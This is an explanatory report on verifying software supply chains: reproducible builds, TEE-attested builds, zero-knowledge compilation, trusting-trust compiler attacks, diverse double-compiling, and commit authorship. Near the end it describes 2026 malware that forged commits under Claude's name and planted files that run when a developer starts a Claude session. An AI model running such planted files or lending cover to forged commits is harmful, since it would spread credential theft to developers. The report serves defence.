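Customers can also protect themselves with a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last three days, for example. PyPI recommends this, but because a cooldown can delay urgent repairs, it advises combining it with a scanner that lets security updates through. PyPI also recommends lock files that contain digests, so that an installation cannot receive new code unless someone has deliberately updated the file.

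A three-day wait would have avoided the harmful versions of TanStack, Guardrails AI and LiteLLM, which were all reported or identified within about two hours. But these attacks were easy to notice because they stole credentials from every machine they could reach, and researchers who watch the registries look for that. The hidden line in E* doesn't steal credentials, so it could easily go unnoticed for three days. A customer who waited would then install it with valid provenance.

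## Can a binary be tied to its source without trusting the builder?

The payment-limit engine's build record lists commit 7d20 as the engine's source. TanStack's harmful packages also had valid build records, so a bank needs stronger evidence that the binary came from that commit.

The bank can check the link in other ways. Independent people can compile the source again and compare the results. The supplier can compile it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or produce a mathematical proof that the compiler ran correctly.

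### Rebuilding the engine and comparing digests

A build is reproducible if it gives identical bytes whenever someone repeats it with the same source, tools and settings. For the payment-limit engine, the check would go like this:

1. The supplier publishes the source code, the binary, and a list of the exact compiler, libraries and settings.
2. Several rebuilders with no ties to the supplier compile commit 7d20 on their own machines.
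3. Each rebuilder signs and publishes the digest of the result.
4. The bank compares these digests with the digest of its own copy.

Suppose the rebuilders all get the digest a41c. If the bank's file has the same digest, it is what commit 7d20 compiles to with the listed tools, and the bank does not need to trust the supplier's build server. If the supplier shipped E*, the engine with the hidden line, the bank's file will have a different digest, and no rebuilder can reproduce that file from commit 7d20. The comparison would also expose a poisoned cache like TanStack's, if the rebuilders start from clean machines and do not restore the same cache.

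A match does not show whether the source is honest. If the hidden line is in commit 7d20, every rebuilder will reproduce it. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025), in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, stress that reproducible builds do not replace source code audits.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a harmless difference, such as a date, changes the digest just as a malicious one does. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi conclude that nobody should trust a binary that fails the comparison, since a single changed bit can be enough for an attack. This rule is practical only if harmless differences are rare.

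The bank also has to decide how many rebuilders must agree. If it accepts a file once *k* of *n* rebuilders match it, an attacker needs *k* dishonest rebuilders to pass off a false file, while *n* − *k* + 1 faulty ones can block a genuine file. With five rebuilders and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. If all five must agree, an attacker needs all five to deceive the bank, but one faulty rebuilder can block every update. The bank can avoid this decision by rebuilding the engine itself, which should take little work for a small rule engine.

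### Why honest builds differ

Compilers and packaging tools put a lot of incidental information into their output. A program may contain the date it was compiled or the path of the developer's source folder. An archive tool may store files in whatever order the disk lists them, which varies between machines. Parts of a parallel build can finish in a different order each time.

Most of these differences are easy to remove. Developers can sort the files, use a standard folder name, and set the environment variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives the tools a fixed date. Digital signatures inside a product are more difficult. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer et al., 2025) gives the example of phone firmware that contains a signed boot loader. Many signature schemes need a fresh random number each time, and making that number predictable could reveal the private key. The signature and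 everything that contains it therefore change with every build.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, measured how often real software passes the test. They studied nixpkgs, a very large collection of open-source packages for the Nix package manager. Each package has a recipe that names all its inputs, and Nix builds it in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else. The team ran 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of the collection dated 2017 to 2023, which took 14,296 hours. They then compared the results with the files the project had originally distributed.

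Apart from one bad snapshot, between 69% and 91% of packages were identical, and the share tended to rise over time. It was about 90.5% in the last snapshot, from April 2023. This still seems to be the best measurement for the whole collection, since *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) continues to cite it.

The average hides large differences between programming languages. Perl packages stayed above 98%, while Haskell packages stayed around 60%. Python packages fell to 6% in June 2020, after an update to the installer pip changed how it compiled files, and reached 98% by 2023. A change to one tool can therefore make thousands of packages fail even if nobody has tampered with them.

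The team also searched the differing files automatically for four common causes.

| Cause | Share of the differing packages examined |
|---|---|
| Build dates | 14.8% |
| Environment variables | 2.2% |
| Build identifiers that change each time | 2.2% |
| Details of the build machine's operating system | 1.3% |
| At least one of these | 19.7% |

The search left about four fifths of the failures unexplained. Repairs were often accidental. Of 100 that the team sampled, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine package updates. An ordinary update can also break reproducibility by accident, so a supplier who wants customers to rely on rebuilding should test every release.

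For each package, Malka and colleagues downloaded the compiler and the other dependencies from the project's official store, so a match shows only that the package follows from its source given those tools. A compromised tool in the store would have affected the original and the rebuilt copy alike.

### Debian's rule and the decay of old builds

Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, does better. An October 2025 copy of the Reproducible Builds project's statistics lists 96.5% of the 37,686 source packages in Debian's trixie release for ordinary PC processors as reproducible and 2.2% as not reproducible. Most of the rest failed to build. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the first fully reproducible Debian image took twelve years.

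In May 2026, Debian's software began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages whose reproducibility gets worse, from "testing", the staging area for the next release. heise's *Debian 14* reports that the rule applies to version 14. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, expects some exceptions. Debian has already made one for the Linux kernel package, using an override file that has been in effect since late June.

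Gevers also distinguishes the stress test that produced the 96.5% figure from reproduce.debian.net, a separate service that uses the recorded build information to try to recreate the files Debian actually ships. The bank needs the second kind of test because it wants to know about the file on its server.

Old releases are harder to check. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds. If the bank investigates a payment five years later, it may find that nobody can compile the engine any more. Rebuilders should therefore publish their digests when a release appears, and someone should keep copies of its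 dependencies. In nixpkgs, where the official store had kept the dependencies, more than 99% of old packages still compiled.

### Few people rebuild

The method protects users only if someone rebuilds the binary and someone acts on the result. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi found very few independent rebuilders in 2025 and knew of no package manager or app store that used the rebuilders' results. Debian's new rule is a step forward, but it applies to packages before a release. A user's computer still does not check several rebuilders' results before installing a file.

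Some tools for independent rebuilding already exist. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), the server software rebuilderd monitors a distribution's official packages and tries to rebuild them, and reproduce.debian.net runs on it. Lila, Malka and Engelen's system for Nix, spreads the work among volunteers. When a volunteer's computer finishes a build, Lila signs a statement linking the digest of the recipe to the digests of the output files and sends it to a shared database. An early version has collected more than 150,000 reports.

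Lila still depends on one central server. The server's operator could withhold a report but could not forge one, because each builder signs its reports with a private key. A bank could therefore choose a few builders it trusts and install an engine only after receiving matching signed reports from enough of them.

### Compiling inside a trusted execution environment

Rebuilding does not help if the supplier keeps the source secret or the build is not deterministic. For these cases, Hugenroth and colleagues propose an "attestable build", in which the ordinary build runs once inside a TEE and the hardware signs a statement of its inputs and outputs.

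A build runs a project's own scripts, which can contain anything. A TEE protects the build from the machine's owner, but TanStack's attacker was already inside the build. The design therefore puts a small observer program in the TEE, along with a separate sandbox in which the build runs.

1. The host starts a fresh TEE from a public disk image.
2. The observer starts the sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions.
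3. Before any project code runs, the sandbox sends the observer the digest of the commit. The observer accepts this digest once and refuses later changes.
4. The build runs. The observer no longer trusts anything in the sandbox.
5. The sandbox sends the observer the digest of the finished file.
6. The hardware signs the measurement of the disk image, the commit digest and the file digest together.
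7. The builder publishes this statement with the file and enters it in a transparency log.

A malicious script could send a false digest in step 5, but the bank compares that digest with the file it received, so the check would fail. The host destroys the TEE after each build, so no files remain that could corrupt the next one.

However, the sandbox has network access. If the build instructions fetch the newest version of a tool, as LiteLLM's in effect did with Trivy, the commit digest does not determine what the build downloads. To fix this, the project has to pin its downloads by digest. The sandbox can also keep a signed log of all network traffic, which would help a later investigation.

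Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to compile eleven pieces of software, including the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. They did not have to change any source code, and they usually changed fewer than ten lines in a workflow file.

| Software | Ordinary server | In the TEE | In the TEE, with a stronger sandbox |
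|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| Clang, a compiler | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All eleven | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

In total, building in the TEE took 14% longer, or 62% longer with the stronger sandbox. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds to each build. NeoVim compiled faster inside, probably because the TEE keeps all its files in memory. These delays are short enough that a supplier could build every release this way.

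The team also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Tamarin found attacks when the customer skipped a check, and proved that no attack exists in the model when the customer performs every check. The proof depends on the TEE being sound.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts the idea to secret source code. The supplier publishes digests of the source and build configuration, along with a measurement of the build result, but keeps the files private. The certificate states that source matching the first digest, built "under some build configuration" matching the second, produces a result with the published measurement. The bank would need an auditor who has read both the source and the build configuration. An auditor who saw only the source could miss a build setting that adds another file, and that file would be enough for the secret payee reference.

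### Kettle's input manifest and hardware signature

The bank can recognise a genuine build TEE only if it knows which measurement to expect. Hugenroth and colleagues recommended producing the first disk image with a reproducible build but left that to future work. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source system that includes this step and compiles software in protected virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX.

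Kettle starts by listing the build's inputs. The project must have a lockfile, which names the exact version and digest of every dependency. Kettle computes a Merkle root over these items in a fixed order:

- the Git commit and the digest of its file tree
- the digest of the lockfile
- each dependency, in alphabetical order
- the compiler and other build tools

Anyone with the same inputs can compute the same root. As with the engine's own manifest, a supplier can prove that one dependency is in the list without revealing the others. Inside the virtual machine, Kettle checks the inputs against their expected digests and stops if any differ.

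After the build, Kettle writes a provenance document in the same in-toto and SLSA format that GitHub's build service uses. The document contains the input root, the list of dependencies, the digests of the finished files, and a random number from whoever requested the build. Kettle then asks the processor for an attestation report. The report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill in:

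report data = SHA-256(provenance document) ‖ random number

The digest takes up the first 32 bytes. When the processor signs the report, it also signs the provenance. The virtual machine holds neither a signing key nor an identity token like the one TanStack's attacker took from the runner's memory.

### Three checks and the expected measurement

To verify the payment-limit engine, the bank would perform three checks on its own computer, without rebuilding anything.

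| Check | What the bank compares | What the check would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware report | The signature with the chip maker's root certificate, the measurement with a list of genuine Kettle releases, and the random number with the build request | A forged or reused report, or an altered copy of Kettle |
| Provenance | The digest of the provenance document with the first 32 bytes of the report data | An edited provenance document |
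| Artefact | The digest of the engine with the one in the provenance | A file that someone swapped after the build |

As with any build record, the bank must also confirm that the provenance names pay/engine and commit 7d20.

Reproducible builds provide a way to make the list of genuine releases. The measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its startup options, the disk image, and Kettle itself. None of these depends on the software that a customer wants to compile, so the developers can make one reproducible image for each Kettle release. Anyone can rebuild that image from the public source, compute the measurement it should produce, and add it to the list. Making a build deterministic is hard, but only Kettle's developers have to do it, not every project that uses Kettle. A bank that doesn't want to rebuild the image can use a signed list from someone else, but it then has to trust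 them.

A known measurement also helps a supplier whose source code is secret. Before sending anything, the supplier can ask the virtual machine for a report that includes a new encryption key. If the measurement is on the list, the supplier uses that key to encrypt the source, so the host never sees it in readable form.

### What Kettle leaves open

Arko and Asad list seven problems that Kettle does not solve: malicious source code, compromised dependencies, ordinary software bugs, flaws in the TEE's hardware or firmware, invasive physical attacks, leaks through side channels such as timing, and a host that refuses to run the build. In the first two cases, the provenance correctly records the harmful commit or package.

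The physical attacks matter most when the builder is not trusted. Arko and Asad treat them as out of scope because they require possession of the machine and special equipment. Five months after their paper, the DDRop attack showed that cheap equipment is enough to forge a measurement on Intel TDX. A supplier who owns the build server could use this attack to pass off an altered copy of Kettle as the original. The altered copy could then write any provenance, including false provenance, and get a genuine signature for it. The bank should therefore ask whose building the machine is in, and accept attested builds only from hardware that the supplier cannot open.

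The list omits another weakness, which Arko and Asad discuss as future work. Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox like the one in the 2025 design, so a project's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that writes the provenance. A malicious script that gained enough control of that machine could alter the record before Kettle computed its digest. The measurement would not reveal this, because the hardware takes it at startup. Kettle also does not yet restrict which files and system calls a build script can use. Arko and Asad say the cryptographic chain holds without these restrictions. That is true of the signatures, but the TanStack attack showed how much an attacker can do from inside a genuine build.

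Kettle also inherits a problem from Git, which by default identifies files and commits with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have found collisions. Git computes the tree digest from the digests of the files, and the commit digest from the tree's, so swapping a file for another with the same SHA-1 digest would leave both unchanged. Arko and Asad's argument that an attacker would need to match the commit and tree digests at once is therefore probably too optimistic. They plan to add a separate modern digest for every source file, which would fix this.

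### Compiling with a mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge virtual machine can prove that a program ran correctly, whether that program is a policy engine or a compiler. Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a compiler inside such a machine in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*.

The supplier and the customer first agree on the compiler's exact binary, which they identify by a digest. The supplier runs this compiler in the virtual machine, which produces a receipt containing the source file's digest, the compiled output, and a proof that links the two. The customer hashes the published source, compares the result with the source digest in the receipt, and verifies the proof against the agreed compiler.

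Ron and Monperrus used the RISC Zero virtual machine and ChibiCC, a C compiler of about 10,000 lines written for teaching. They compiled 252 programs, 200 of which were randomly generated by a test tool. The other 52 were source files from two widely used cryptographic libraries, 31 from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium. All 252 proofs verified. The times below are medians.

| | Random programs | OpenSSL files | libsodium files |
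|---|---|---|---|
| Normal compilation | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
| Verification | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Receipt size | 2.8 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |

The slowest program, with 83 KB of source code, took 979 seconds and produced a 114 MB receipt. Proving a compilation took roughly 10,000 to 40,000 times as long as running it. Even at the lower ratio, proving the 54-minute Clang build would take about a year.

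Verification is also slow, which undermines the case for the method here. A customer who has the public source and the agreed compiler could recompile an OpenSSL file in 2 milliseconds and compare the output, instead of taking 49 seconds to verify a proof. Verification took almost as long for the smallest programs as for the largest, so most of that time is fixed overhead that better software might reduce. A proof would then make sense for large builds, or when the customer cannot see the source and relies on an auditor who can.

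The researchers also changed the compiler, the source and the output, and tried to reuse old receipts. The verifier rejected every attempt, as expected if the proofs and digests are sound.

The proof covers only the step from source code to assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions that ChibiCC outputs. Other tools still have to turn the assembly code into a program and join it with libraries. The bank could do this itself, since these steps are fast and usually easy to repeat. Ron and Monperrus also chose source files that ChibiCC can handle and left out files with features such as embedded assembly code, which cryptographic libraries often use for speed. The method works, but it is years behind the other two in the range of software it can handle.

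### Whom does the bank have to trust?

| Method | The bank must trust | It need not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Itself, or enough of the rebuilders | The supplier's build machines |
| Attested build | The chip maker, the software that observes the build, and everyone who can open the machine | The machine's other software and its remote administrators |
| Proven compilation | The proof system, its software, and the tools that finish the binary | Any person or machine that took part in the compilation |

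Rebuilding is the best choice for the payment-limit engine because the source is public and short, the bank can compile it without help, and a mismatch would expose E* no matter how the hidden line got into the binary. An attested build is better when the source is secret or the build is too irregular to repeat, as long as someone other than the supplier controls the build machine.

Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest combining these two methods. Several attested builders, each using a different manufacturer's chips, compile the same reproducible source. If they all produce the same file, that file is correct as long as at least one manufacturer's TEE is sound, and the bank doesn't have to know which one. Since DDRop, it would be sensible to require the builders to have different owners as well as different chips.

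All three methods take the compiler as given. The rebuilders download it, Kettle records its digest, and in Ron and Monperrus's method, the two sides agree on it in advance. If that compiler adds the hidden line whenever it compiles the payment-limit engine, the rebuilders will all get the same digest, the hardware report will be genuine, and the proof will pass verification.

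## Can the build tools themselves be trusted?

A bank can't confirm that its compiler is safe just by reading the compiler's source code, because the bank compiles the payment-limit engine with the compiler's binary, which an earlier compiler produced. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so the earlier compiler was often an older version of the same program, which came from one older still. If any of them was compromised, the fault may have passed down to today's binary without remaining in any source code. Rebuilding the engine doesn't solve this. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) acknowledges that people who check binaries by rebuilding them are still exposed to such an attack.

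### The Multics trap doors

Karger and Schell, two US Air Force researchers, described the problem in 1974 after testing the security of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their report with commentary.

Karger and Schell had changed the binary of one system routine so that anyone who supplied a 72-bit password could read or write protected memory. The password kept other users from setting off the trap door by accident, much as the secret payee reference does in E*, the engine with the hidden line. Such a change disappears when somebody recompiles the routine from clean source. They had to move the trap door once because the first routine they chose was due for recompilation. After they told Honeywell, the manufacturer, it recompiled the second routine too.

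Their report also described a trap door that would survive recompilation. Someone could alter the compiler to add hidden code whenever it compiled a protected part of Multics. Because the compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, the altered version could also recognise its own source code and put the alteration into each new copy of itself. Karger and Schell did not build this, but they estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, none of which had taken more than 90 hours of work. They thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a small sum.

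### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built it. He explained how in a lecture published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), which he gave in 1983, according to *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004). The lecture begins with a harmless example of a compiler that retains information its source code does not contain.

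In C, programmers write "\n" for a new line. Suppose they want to add "\v" for a vertical tab, which has character code 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise "\v", so it rejects a new compiler source that uses it. The programmers therefore write 11 in the source, compile it, and install the result. This new compiler recognises "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number is then no longer in the source, but each compiler binary still contains it and copies it into the next compiler it builds.

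Hidden code can survive in the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the C compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password that he knew. The other recognised the compiler's own source and reinserted both pieces. After compiling this version and installing the binary, he could delete both pieces from the source.

A compiler altered in this way could turn the payment-limit engine into E*, although the engine's source and the compiler's were both clean.

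Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels. He credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell recognised it as theirs and sent him a copy.

Thompson also tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. A mistake in his code made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, though Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* tells this story to correct Wheeler's earlier statement that nobody detected the attack. The page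 also lists a later demonstration of the same attack in the compiler for Rust, the language the Cedar engine is written in.

### Diverse double-compiling

For many years there was no practical way to check a compiler for such code. Henry Spencer suggested one in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009) developed, proved and tested it in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method needs a second compiler that can compile the first one's source.

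Here, A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its published source, and T is the second compiler. In the simplest case, the supplier says that A came from compiling S with an earlier copy of A.

| Step | If A is honest | If A contains Thompson's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compile S with A | The result is A | The result is A |
| 2. Compile S with T, and call the result B | B does what S says | B does what S says |
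| 3. Compile S with B, and call the result C | C is identical to A | C lacks the hidden code |
| 4. Compare C with A | They match | They differ |

The first step only confirms that the checker has the right source, settings and tools. Wheeler found that even this often fails, because many organisations don't record everything they need to repeat a build.

The third step relies on B and A behaving alike. They are different files because T and A are different compilers and translate S into different machine instructions. But if T compiled S correctly and A has not been tampered with, B and A both behave as S specifies. Programs that behave alike must give the same output for the same input, so B and A produce identical files when they compile S, and the file that A produces is A itself.

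Sometimes a different compiler, the "parent", produced A. The checker then compiles the parent's source with T and uses the result to compile A's source. If c(s, X) means the result of compiling source s with compiler X, the test is

A = c(source of A, c(source of parent, T))

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. Another was a small Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted, and the comparison exposed the corruption.

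### What does a match prove?

Wheeler formally proved that if the files match and the method's assumptions hold, the compiler's binary always behaves as its source specifies. A second proof shows that the files will match under normal conditions if the compilers have not been tampered with. A mismatch therefore means that at least one of these conditions has failed, which could be due to an attack or an ordinary bug.

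The main assumptions are these:

- T must understand the language in which the parent's source is written, including any unusual features that the source uses.
- The parent compiler must be deterministic.
- The checker must have good reason to believe that T, the computer, the comparison program and the downloads contain nothing that would affect this particular test.

The last assumption allows T to be slow, to produce code for another kind of processor, or even to contain malicious code, provided that the malicious code does not interfere with compiling the source under test.

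de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, object that a backdoor can survive if an attacker has compromised both compilers. They are right, but the attacker has to make both compilers insert the same hidden code into A. The defender can also choose T after the attack, write it from scratch, keep it secret, or repeat the test with several compilers. A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness would be a good choice for T. On its own it would not settle the matter, because, as de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira point out, the proof is no help if someone has tampered with the proven compiler's binary.

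One proposed method compares source and binary without a second compiler. Simple rules assign one number to the source and another to the compiled program, and the numbers match only if the compiled program contains all the statements of the source, in order, and nothing else. So far this works for a restricted version of C, which is too limited for an ordinary compiler.

As with a rebuilt engine, a match does not show whether the source is honest. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler gives this as an example of something his method would not typically detect. Somebody still has to read the compiler's source after a match, but that is normal work for programmers, unlike checking a compiler's machine code by hand.

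Few people have used the method outside research. Wheeler knows of one public case, in which developers checked the C compiler in GNU Mes, a small program for building other compilers. They compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with a different compiler, and got the same file each time. Wheeler considers this only moderately strong evidence, because three of the tests used versions of the same compiler and the distributions share many components.

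### The altered utility in NixOS

A build uses many tools besides the compiler. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one of these tools could do. The team, which includes the three researchers who earlier measured how many packages in the nixpkgs collection rebuild identically, studied NixOS, the Linux distribution built from nixpkgs.

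A distribution has to start from some ready-made binaries, called the bootstrap seed, because compiling a compiler requires an existing compiler. The NixOS seed contained about twenty programs. The researchers altered one, a utility called strip, which removes information that finished programs do not need. They left all the source code and build instructions unchanged and built a complete graphical installer for NixOS.

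The installer contained 3,791 programs that the researchers could start from the command line. All of them carried the researchers' addition, a harmless message, except the Firefox browser, whose build skips the altered utility. No package failed to build, and no functional test failed, including tests that installed NixOS from scratch and operated its graphical programs. The alteration also survived in the final set of build tools, although NixOS had compiled those tools from clean source and they no longer referred to the seed.

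The message was meant to be seen, so the experiment shows how far an alteration can spread but little about how long a concealed one would last. The experiment also covered only one distribution and one type of processor.

Rebuilding would not have revealed the change. A rebuilder who starts from the same seed runs the same altered utility and gets the same bytes, so an infected distribution could still get a perfect score for reproducibility. Changing only the compiler would not have helped either, because the utility runs after the compiler finishes and would have altered both files that the checker compares.

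This is a gap in the usual way of applying diverse double-compiling, but probably not in the method itself, although Malka and colleagues present it as one. In a mailing-list exchange from the year of his dissertation, Wheeler said the word "compiler" could reasonably include other components (quoted in Evron, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). If the checker also replaces the utility with an independent one in the first round, the altered copy never processes the files, and the final comparison should expose it. It is hard to know which tools to replace, however. Malka and colleagues found close to forty utilities that the standard build steps call by name, and concluded that at least one other could carry the same attack.

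### Building everything from 357 bytes

Another remedy is to make the seed so small that people can read it. The Bootstrappable Builds project promotes this approach, and GNU Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, has taken it furthest. Janneke (2023) announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that Guix could build more than 22,000 packages from a chain that begins with a 357-byte program.

That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, such as 58, and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring any comments. Its source is a list of such digits with a comment explaining what each instruction does. A person can therefore check all 357 bytes of the binary against the source by hand, which is why Guix's manual treats the binary itself as source code.

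Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more capable one. After several steps, the chain produces a compiler for simple C, which builds GNU Mes. Mes contains an interpreter of about 5,000 lines and a better C compiler. That compiler builds TinyCC, a small but practical compiler, which leads to a version of GCC from the 1990s or early 2000s and then to newer ones. The chain doesn't use a large ready-made compiler in which an attacker could hide code. But someone could still hide an alteration in the source code for any step, so people have to review all of it, including the old versions.

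In 2023, Guix also used another ready-made program to direct the first builds. It was about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0. LWN's article on the project was titled *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023). A program that directs a build could in principle alter the results, so users had to trust more than the 357 bytes that started the chain of compilers. The chain also worked only on ordinary PC processors.

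*A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a thread on the project's forum, reports that NixOS developers have since also merged a full-source bootstrap into the main nixpkgs collection. In *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a log of their chat room from 28 January, one developer confirms that the old archives of ready-made binaries are gone on the platforms concerned. Malka and colleagues had tested a version that still used such an archive. With the new chain, an attacker could not repeat their experiment by replacing a program in the archive.

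### The processor, the firmware and the kernel

The NixOS developer also listed what the new build still needs besides source code: the processor and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that carries out Nix's build instructions, and the tiny seed. The kernel handles every file a build reads or writes, so a malicious kernel could change a compiler as the build saves it to disk. According to *Nixpkgs Stdenv*, a project called live-bootstrap could remove the need for a ready-made kernel and Nix program.

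The hardware has to be trusted too. Wheeler thinks his method could work for chips, but sees two obstacles. Companies that license parts of a chip's design often don't let the manufacturer know what those parts contain, and no one has a cheap way to test whether two chips are identical. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that a single employee at a chip factory could have planted. The malicious part can be as small as one logic gate. A newer X-ray technique may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plans without destroying it, but a bank can't use it to check its own servers.

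As with attested builds, the bank can make such sabotage less useful by repeating the build on a processor from a different manufacturer. This does not protect the engine from a sabotaged processor in the server that later runs it.

### Are such attacks likely?

Attackers have targeted build tools before. In 2015, somebody persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and the counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. In an operation disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming tools of at least three gaming companies so that the tools built a tampered library into the companies' products. Reviewers of the products' source code would have seen nothing wrong in either case.

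However, neither attack needed a compiler that reinfects its successors. Replacing the false tools with genuine ones and rebuilding the software should have been enough to remove the malicious code. Apart from Thompson's demonstration, the closest case to a real one on Wheeler's page is a programmer's recollection of a compiler that a former graduate student had poisoned. The compiler reinfected itself after recompilation and gave the student a secret login password. The story comes from an answer on a website and is hard to check.

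This short list is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a successful one would be hard to notice. Wheeler argues that governments have reason to attempt one, because whoever controls a popular compiler can tamper with almost everything people build with it. He concedes that attackers have easier options, such as exploiting an accidental bug, replacing a finished binary, bribing a supplier's employee, or putting the malicious code in the source and hoping nobody reads it.

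The 2026 supply-chain attacks on TanStack, Guardrails AI and LiteLLM all used easier routes: stolen credentials or a poisoned build cache. For a company with one payment engine, protecting those credentials and rebuilding each release will probably prevent far more harm than checking the ancestry of its compiler. The distributions are better placed to check compiler ancestry, since one bootstrap from a readable seed serves all their users.

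## Can anyone prove who wrote the engine?

If the hidden line is in commit 7d20 itself, checking the build and the compiler won't help the bank. Somebody has to read the source. If the bank can't read all of it, or doubts that it would recognise a disguised exception, it will want to know who wrote the code.

The engine's "author" could mean the name on the commit, the account that pushed it to the hosting site, the key that signed it, or the person or AI system that composed the code. These usually match in an honest project, but an attacker can make them differ, and only some of them can be checked.

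| | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the commit | No check, since whoever makes the commit types the name | Any false name |
| Account that pushed it | The hosting site's activity logs | A thief using the account |
| Key that signed it | Anyone with the public key can verify the signature | A stolen key, or a site that signs for its users |
| Person or AI that composed it | No direct check, though session logs and witnesses can help | Code that someone wrote elsewhere and pasted in |

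### IronWorm's false names and dates

Git, which most projects use to track source code, stores an author, a committer and a date with every commit. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains that users can set both names on their own computers. They can also set the date.

*IronWorm* (2026), from the software security company JFrog, describes malware that took advantage of this. The malware stole developers' credentials and used them to add copies of itself to other projects. JFrog found 57 backdated commits across nine GitHub organisations. The malware named "claude" as the author, so that a new build script would look like routine work by an AI coding assistant, and copied the date of the project's last genuine commit. One malicious commit therefore appeared to be about 13 years old, although Claude did not exist then.

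GitHub's activity logs corrected the date and name on the commits, showing that they were only a few days old and that an account called ocrybit had pushed them. But ocrybit was a developer whose credentials the malware had stolen, so the logs still led only to a victim. JFrog also found code for altering projects' workflows under the names of well-known bots, though it never saw the malware use that code.

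### What a "Verified" badge means

A developer can sign a commit, and the signature covers its files, names and date. GitHub usually checks the signature against the public keys the user has added to their account and marks the commit "Verified" if the signature is valid.

GitHub's "Verified" badge is weaker evidence of authorship than it looks. According to *About commit signature verification*, GitHub signs the commit with its own key when a user edits a file on the website. Someone who has taken over an account can therefore get verified commits without stealing a signing key.

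GitHub also keeps the badge after the owner revokes the key. If a thief signs a commit on Monday and the owner revokes the key on Tuesday, Monday's commit stays verified. This lets old, legitimate commits stay verified when a developer leaves, but it means the bank has to compare the time of verification with the time of the theft.

Also, the signature belongs to the committer, who may have named somebody else as the author. By default, GitHub still marks such a commit "Verified". If the named author has turned on "vigilant mode", GitHub instead marks it "Partially verified" to warn readers that the author may not have consented.

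### The keyv attack

keyv is a small JavaScript library for storing data. npm recorded about 620 million downloads of it in the month before 4 August 2026, when an attacker took over its maintainer's account.

Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) lists two kinds of malicious commit. Some were unsigned and added credential-stealing code to the next release. Others carried the name of GitHub's automation bot and a valid signature from GitHub, and planted files that could run the same malware when a developer opened the project in an editor or started a Claude session. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) notes that the verification badge on such a commit proves that GitHub signed it, not that the maintainer authorised it.

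The malware then spread to other people's projects. Aguirre, in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, found that it could create commits there with Claude named as the author, using a GitHub interface that signs commits automatically. These commits had GitHub's signature as well as a false name, while IronWorm's had only the false name. Aguirre suspects that developers who see AI-written commits all day had stopped reading them closely. He counted 434 affected packages.

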